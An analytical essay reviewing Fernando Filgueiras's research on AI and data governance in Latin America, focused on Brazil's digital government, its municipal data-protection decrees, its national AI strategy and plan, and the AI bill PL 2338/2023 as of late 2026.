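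The comment expresses more concern about semi-democratic governments. China spent decades building its system on top of neighbourhood committees and local police, but a government without such institutions can now buy much of the technology ready-made. PRIO and Chu and colleagues therefore largely agree about fragile democracies. The trade figures are a reason for some caution about blaming the exporter. *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade* (2023) finds that Chinese exports cluster in poorer countries and American high-technology exports in richer ones, and warns against sweeping claims about their political effects. A government can also use imported surveillance technology to tighten its control without producing any AI itself, so success in AI development, which Filgueiras studies, is a poor guide to this danger.

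### What Latin American strategies promise

Filgueiras has also compared governments' stated plans for AI. *Artificial Intelligence Policy Regimes* uses "regimes" in another sense, to mean the ideas, interests and institutions behind a government's approach to a problem, and applies the concept to national AI strategies. In *Desafíos de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, published in the journal *Revista del CLAD*, Filgueiras (2023) makes a more detailed comparison of Latin America, sorting the contents of eight national strategies into technical, ethical and regulatory levels.

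| Country | Technical | Ethical | Regulatory | Regional cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | None | Values and good practice for developers | None | No |
| Brazil | Shared public data, research finance, training | Principles and training | Instruments based on OECD models | No |
| Chile | Research finance, shared public infrastructure | Principles that cover gender and work | Privacy, consumer protection, risk assessments | No |
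| Colombia | Research finance through partnerships | National ethical framework | No clear mechanism | Yes |
| Dominican Republic | Data storage for the Caribbean | Principles based on human rights | None | Yes |
| Mexico | None | OECD principles | A subcommittee and consultations, no specific rules for AI | No |
| Peru | Digital and data infrastructure | None | None | No |
| Uruguay | Standards for sound systems | OECD principles, human oversight | Training and accountability within government | No |

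Seven of the eight national strategies address ethics, but only Chile's discusses regulation in much detail. Filgueiras argues that governments in the region mistake a code of ethics for a regulatory policy. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, the strategies contain norms for developers but no "or else", meaning no sanction for those who break them.

The article also draws on an earlier comparison of how governments in the region designed these policies. Argentina's strategy is *bricolage*, in which policymakers facing political uncertainty revised the strategy repeatedly and ended up with instruments that didn't fit together. Brazil's is "non-design", a list of aims without the means to reach them or a way to measure progress. Filgueiras adds that Brazil's strategy did not involve the interested parties, although the G20 study credits it with an extensive public consultation. Both can be true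 only if the government consulted people and then ignored what they said.

Twelve other countries had no official strategy at the time, including Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the region's clearest autocracies. Having a strategy is not the same as developing AI, but these cases suggest that authoritarian rule does little to advance AI in a state that lacks money or administrative capacity.

Strategies also give an incomplete picture of regulation. Peru's strategy does not cover it, yet the country had an AI law in 2023, as Deslandes (2026) reports for the International Bar Association in *Artificial intelligence*. The law classifies systems by their risk to human rights and requires human oversight and record-keeping for AI used to hire or dismiss workers. El Salvador, which had no strategy in Filgueiras's comparison, passed an AI law in 2025, and the legislatures of Chile and Brazil are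 considering bills. The criticism that the strategies omit regulation was fair to most of them, but it no longer describes the region.

Filgueiras also warned that governments would copy regulation they lacked the capacity to apply, and this warning has proved more accurate. The new laws and bills mostly follow the European Union's model. Andrea Saffie, a Chilean lawyer whom Deslandes interviewed, says that the model's requirements for documentation, testing and incident reports can strain regulators with few resources.

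### Dependence on foreign infrastructure

Filgueiras uses dependency theory, which Latin American social scientists developed in the twentieth century, to explain why governments that want AI avoid regulating it. In the theory's classic form, poorer countries export cheap raw materials, import expensive manufactured goods and never build up the technology to escape this position. Filgueiras argues that data are now one of these raw materials. Latin Americans produce them, foreign companies store and process them, and the region then buys the resulting services. According to the article, Latin America has 41 cloud providers and Europe has 308. A government that relies on foreign companies fears that strict rules will drive them away, so it settles for ethical principles.

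Filgueiras combines this with the idea of "data colonialism", from Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who argue that companies turn people's social lives into raw inputs for profit. The main example is an Argentine government service that runs on Meta's Facebook Messenger. It sends pregnant women advice for each week of pregnancy and reminds them of check-ups, which about 30 per cent of pregnant women in Argentina miss. The partnership doesn't specify how Meta collects the women's data or how that data will be protected, and there are no reports on whether the service works.

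Foreign ownership is only part of what makes the case troubling. An Argentine company with the same vague agreement could misuse the same data, and a strict contract with an independent auditor would reduce the risk from either company. Dependence on foreign servers and loss of control over data often occur together, but they need different remedies. The raw-materials comparison has the same weakness as the grazing one, since sharing data doesn't use them up. The region instead loses bargaining power, privacy and a share of the profits.

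The number of cloud providers is also a poor measure of independence, since Europe has 308 and still relies heavily on Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Filgueiras's better evidence is the variation within Latin America. He treats Brazil and Chile, which have invested in public digital infrastructure, as partial exceptions to the reliance on big technology companies. This suggests that dependent governments still have some choice.

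Latam-GPT is a recent test of the argument. Chile led the launch of this language model in February 2026, and Deslandes describes it as the first open-source model trained on Latin American data. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, called it "strategic and urgent" for the region to take part in developing AI. The project goes against the colonial pattern in one respect, because people in the region helped turn its data into a finished product. Chile led the launch even though its national strategy was among the six that didn't mention regional cooperation, so a strategy may be a poor predictor of what a country does later.

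The gain is smaller for infrastructure. A model that serves millions of people needs data centres and advanced chips, and Latin America doesn't make those chips. *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter on power within and between countries, warns that "AI sovereignty" is expensive for developing countries and doesn't always work. An open model gives a government a cheaper kind of independence, because a ministry that falls out with its cloud provider can move the model to another one. But foreign companies can copy an open model too, so openness won't by itself keep the profits in the region. Much depends on whether governments adopt open models for services like Argentina's pregnancy assistant, and on what they require of the company that runs the servers.

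## Digital government, data rules and AI regulation in Brazil

Brazil has invested in public computing since the 1960s, and Filgueiras argues that software has since reformed the state without anyone announcing a reform. In *The Silent Reform*, Filgueiras (2023) named this idea and presented digital governance as a strategy for reforming the state. In *Mudanças sociais, instrumentos digitais de ação pública e reengenharia sociotécnica do Estado*, Filgueiras (2025) calls the process "sociotechnical reengineering", or changing how the state works by changing its digital tools.

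Digital reform is harder to see than earlier reforms because it comes one system at a time. New Public Management treated citizens as customers and divided the state into specialised agencies, so people had to go from one office to another to get a single service. The governance reforms of the 2000s and 2010s tried to coordinate those agencies, until political setbacks undid much of the work. In a digital reform, an agency might move benefit claims from a counter to an app that accepts only verified accounts. People who can't verify an account would then stop receiving the benefit, even though Congress never voted to change who qualifies.

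The state computing company SERPRO dates from 1964, and Dataprev, which handles social protection data, from 1974. In 2016 the federal government adopted a Digital Governance Strategy and began to bring its services together on Gov.br. Filgueiras and Lui (2022), in *Designing data governance in Brazil*, take part of this history from a 2019 study of digital public services by Filgueiras, Flávio Cireno and Pedro Palotti. They cite it for the claims that the state collected data mainly for taxation and social protection, and that these early choices shaped what later governments could do. These claims fit the idea of gradual change through technology, but they don't show whether citizens got better services.

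"Silent" is also a slight exaggeration, since the government published its strategy and promoted Gov.br heavily. But Filgueiras worries about how the new tools would change the balance of power between officials and citizens, which got little public debate.

### The dangers of reform by technical means

Filgueiras borrows from Pierre Lascoumes and Patrick Le Galès the view that every tool of government reflects an idea of how the state should treat people, so none is purely technical. Brazilian bureaucrats have often chosen such tools themselves and paid little attention to their social effects. The dangers of digital tools include surveillance, biased decisions that repeat old injustices, people manipulating the system to their advantage, and technology adopted without a clear problem to solve.

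Most of the proposed safeguards, namely data governance, human control, audits and regulation, also appear in Filgueiras's other work. The essay adds public investment in infrastructure, as well as "co-design", in which citizens help define a problem and test possible solutions before an agency chooses a system. In the app example, co-design would probably have revealed the verification problem early if the agency had invited people without an account.

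Filgueiras is more optimistic about the technology than his argument justifies. He credits platforms and blockchain, a shared record that many computers verify, with removing intermediaries such as clerks and notaries. But a platform replaces the clerk with another intermediary, the software supplier, who is harder to challenge. A blockchain can show that nobody has altered a land record since it was entered, but not that the record was true in the first place.

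The essay also exists in a Spanish version about Latin America as a whole, and the Portuguese version, about Brazil, is milder. In the Spanish text, *Cambios sociales y reingeniería sociotécnica del Estado*, Filgueiras (2025) describes the new wave of reform as driven by technique "at the expense of politics". At the same point in the Portuguese version, he credits the reform with democratic potential. He also links earlier governance reforms to growing authoritarianism in the Spanish text, but to "technocracy" in the Portuguese one. Filgueiras already worked for the Ministry of Education when both came out, so the job alone doesn't explain the difference.

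### Why federal agencies guard their data

Digital reform depends on agencies sharing data, but Brazilian agencies often don't want to. To find out why, Filgueiras and Lui conducted seven interviews between August and October 2021 with members of the Central Data Governance Committee, on which seven federal bodies each had one seat. They used a framework of Ostrom's to analyse the interviews, examining the rules people face, what they compete for, and how they interact.

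The committee faced conflicting rules on data sharing. The National Tax Code of 1966 forbids officials to disclose taxpayers' finances, and data managers came to treat it as a general ban on sharing personal data. Decree 10,046 of 2019 created the committee to make sharing easier and to build a single register of all citizens, with their addresses, identity documents, and health and education data. The LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018, made officials accountable for the purpose, necessity and security of any sharing.

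Members used whichever rule suited them. The digital government secretariat wanted more sharing, while the Federal Revenue, which collects the most data, pointed to the tax code and to weak security elsewhere. One interviewee marked the databases sent to other agencies, apparently to make leaks traceable, and explained, "I do not trust anyone." Another complained that managers think they own the data, but admitted that their duties under the LGPD gave them some reason to resist.

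The Federal Revenue also secured a rule that the committee must decide by consensus, which gave every member a veto. If each of seven members independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, a majority vote would almost always pass it, but all seven would agree only 48 per cent of the time (0.9⁷). The committee classified databases by risk and issued guidance on the LGPD, but some members thought the citizen register was making no progress. SERPRO and Dataprev, the two companies that store and process much of the data, had no seat on the committee.

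Filgueiras and Lui conclude that data policy is *path dependent*, meaning that early choices make later change harder. When rules are ambiguous, officials fall back on the older, more restrictive reading. This is plausible, but present-day incentives could explain much of this behaviour. An official who shares data is blamed for any leak, while another agency benefits, so the official would hesitate even if the 1966 code had never existed. Seven interviews on one committee can't separate the two explanations. The difference matters for policy because amending the code would achieve little if fear of blame is the main obstacle.

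The study also tends to treat refusal to share data as a policy failure. Yet a register combining everyone's health, education and identity data would attract thieves and tempt any government that wanted to watch its opponents. In September 2022 the Supreme Court partly sided with caution. It allowed sharing under the decree only for specific and legitimate purposes, and ordered the government to make the committee's membership more independent and plural.

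### What cities did with the LGPD

Brazil's municipalities must also apply the LGPD, and they write their own decrees on how to do so. In *The institutional design of data governance in Brazil*, Filgueiras, Lui and colleagues (2025) searched for these decrees in January 2023 in the 54 cities that were state capitals or had more than 500,000 inhabitants, and found them in only 27. They split the 27 decrees into 905 statements and coded each with institutional grammar, a method that breaks a rule into who must do what, when, and what happens if they don't. Two people coded every decree and then resolved their disagreements.

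| Part of the rule | Most common | Rare or absent |
|---|---|---|
| May, must or must not | Obligation (781) | Permission (97), prohibition (27) |
| Who | Municipal administration (464) | Citizens and users (10), civil society organisations (0) |
| Type of action | Assigning competences (440) | Data sharing (28), rights (17), monitoring (6) |
| What the action affects | Management and processes (514) | Products (2) |

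The first measure, *restrictiveness*, is the share of statements that impose an obligation. Over all the decrees it comes to 781 / 905, or 86 per cent, and no city scored below 70 per cent. (The article defines restrictive words as including prohibitions but leaves them out of the count. Adding them would raise the figure to 89 per cent.)

The second measure, *entropy*, comes from Claude Shannon's theory of information and describes how varied a decree is. If p is the share of statements that fall into a category, such as one type of actor, then

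Entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

Three invented decrees of eight statements each illustrate the entropy measure. In the first, all eight statements concern the city administration, so its share (p) is 1 and the entropy is 0. In the second, four concern the administration and four concern companies, so each share is 0.5 and the entropy is 1. In the third, four types of actor have two statements each, and the entropy is 2. Entropy rises when there are more categories and when the statements are spread more evenly among them.

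Filgueiras and colleagues treat a score above 1 as high, and find such scores for actors in Brasília, Caxias do Sul, Porto Velho and Recife. By the printed formula, however, two equally common actors would produce a score of 1, and the 16 categories in the article's table of actors would allow scores up to 4, so most of these decrees look rather uniform.

A high score is also hard to interpret because the article presents variety among actors as a sign of participation but elsewhere treats entropy as a source of disorder. A decree that divides duties among six city hall departments would score well without giving residents any role. The discussion describes most cities as open to civil society organisations, but these never appear as actors in the 905 statements. The article's conclusion, that the decrees leave little room for anyone outside the bureaucracy, fits the data much better.

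### Are restrictive rules a cost or a protection?

Filgueiras and colleagues see the high restrictiveness mainly as a drawback. They argue that cities have chosen bureaucratic control over innovation and that this will hold back data sharing and "smart city" projects, which use data to run services such as transport. But the index can't show this, because it counts all obligations equally. A duty to tell residents about a data leak within three days, which protects people, adds as much to the count as a duty to collect three signatures before sharing a bus timetable, which mostly wastes time.

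The administration is so often the actor that more than half of the obligations may well fall on it. One would expect a data protection law to limit the body that holds the data. The index also leaves out penalties, and the article doesn't report how many statements have an "or else". A city could therefore score 0.9 on restrictiveness and still have no way to make its departments comply.

The researchers didn't measure innovation either, and they describe the study as exploratory. A test would compare the outcomes of digital projects and data leaks in cities with different kinds of decree, allowing for differences in money and staff. The 27 cities without a decree would be a useful comparison group, since the LGPD applies to them anyway.

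The gaps in the decrees give some support to the worry about innovation. Brazilian public bodies may do only what the law authorises, so a lack of clear permission can block a project as firmly as a ban. Only 28 statements concern data sharing, and the researchers found no answers on international data flows or on how to assess the risk of sharing with companies. Even fewer statements, 17, concern rights. The decrees mostly set out which office does what, so they do rather little for either innovation or protection.

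### From EBIA to a plan with a budget

Brazil's first national AI strategy, EBIA, had a similar gap between aims and means. Filgueiras called it "non-design" in the Latin American comparison, and an article he co-wrote explains how it came about. The Ministry of Science, Technology, Innovations and Communications prepared the strategy in 2019 and 2020 with a UNESCO consultancy, a review of foreign strategies and an online public consultation. It published EBIA in 2021 without systematising the public's suggestions or showing what it had done with them.

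EBIA has nine themes. Three apply to all areas (regulation and ethics, governance, and international relations), and six cover particular areas, such as education, industry and public security. The main criticism is that these themes came without policy instruments, assigned responsibilities, or a way to monitor results. For example, the strategy called for digital literacy from childhood, but the Ministry of Education had no part in designing the strategy. The governance theme gave no role to the national data protection authority.

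Brazil's AI strategy, EBIA, did not coordinate the country's existing policies, including tax incentives for technology companies, AI research centres, open data rules and regulatory sandboxes. Companies could keep their tax breaks without offering anything in return, and research groups had no shared priorities. Filgueiras and his co-author blame this on a populist president, Jair Bolsonaro, combined with a ministry that preferred technical work to negotiating with the people affected.

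The argument about integration is convincing because readers can check the document for budgets, deadlines and responsible ministries. The argument that EBIA held back the development of AI is weaker, because that development depends on many other factors. The same article describes courts, banks and city police forces adopting AI while the strategy did very little.

In July 2024, President Lula's government presented the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), which addresses several of these complaints. It set out about R$23 billion of spending for 2024 to 2028 and listed specific actions under five headings: infrastructure, training, public services, business innovation and regulation. Around R$14 billion was for business innovation and only about R$100 million for regulation and governance. The plan supplied the instruments that EBIA lacked and put much more emphasis on public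 computing and Brazilian language models. But ministries could still spend the money on separate, uncoordinated projects. The plan also couldn't impose duties on private companies, which requires a law.

### PL 2338/2023

Brazil's main AI bill is PL 2338/2023, which the Senate passed in December 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk and sets stricter requirements for the riskier ones.

| Tier | Examples | Main consequence |
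|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk | Systems meant to create child sexual abuse material; government social scoring | Ban |
| High risk | Systems that decide on hiring, admission to education or access to public benefits | Impact assessment and human oversight |
| Other systems | A spam filter | Few duties, such as basic information and non-discrimination |

Developers of generative and general-purpose models would have additional duties. Everyone would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, and people affected by a high-risk system could also ask for an explanation, contest a decision and request human review. The data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate a national system of regulators, each responsible for its own sector. Fines could reach R$50 million per violation, or 2 per cent of a company's revenue.

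Filgueiras appears to have taken no public position on the contents of PL 2338. The article on EBIA mentions an AI regulation bill without giving its number, approves of the public participation in it, and warns that Brazil might fail to balance innovation with protection. Judged by the criteria in Filgueiras's published work, PL 2338 has the penalties that the region's AI strategies lacked, and a body to impose them. It also covers much of what the 2021 article on AI in public administration asked for, especially a public authority over data and explanations of decisions, which a rejected benefit claimant could use in an appeal.

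Perhaps the bill's biggest weakness is that Article 12 says a company "may", rather than "must", assess how risky its system is before releasing it. CGI.br, the internet steering committee, objected to this in a technical note of March 2026. The duties for high-risk systems apply only once somebody has recognised a system as high-risk, so a company that skips the assessment may never find out that it has those duties, or may claim that it didn't know. CGI.br proposes making the assessment mandatory, with a simpler procedure for small companies and low-impact systems. This change would make the bill more restrictive on the index used for the municipal decrees, but it would also protect people better.

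CGI.br also wants to delete Article 77, which leaves AI that moderates online content to a separate law. Without that change, the bill would do little about the platforms that most concerned Filgueiras and Almeida in 2021. The committee praises the bill's "polycentric" structure, which is much like the one Filgueiras and Almeida favour, but it has an interest in the matter because it has offered to join the new regulatory system. Spreading decisions across many bodies will require many competent regulators, and Filgueiras has warned that Latin American governments copy rules they lack the capacity to apply. If companies don't assess their own systems, the ANPD and the sector regulators will have to find the dangerous ones.

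The bill has moved slowly in the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out an immediate vote and wanted agreement with the Senate first, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Any amendments would send the bill back to the Senate. The rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report. By July the vote had been postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

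In August a council that advises Congress on communications discussed whether journalists and other content producers should be paid for material that AI tools use, according to Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026). Ribeiro kept promoting the digital economy during the election campaign, as PB Agora described in *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). In December the Chamber finished voting on a different bill, on competition in digital markets, as it announced in *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*. As of early December 2026, PL 2338 appears to be still waiting for a vote there. Bills from the Senate don't lapse when the Chamber's term ends, so the deputies who take office in February 2027 could still pass it.
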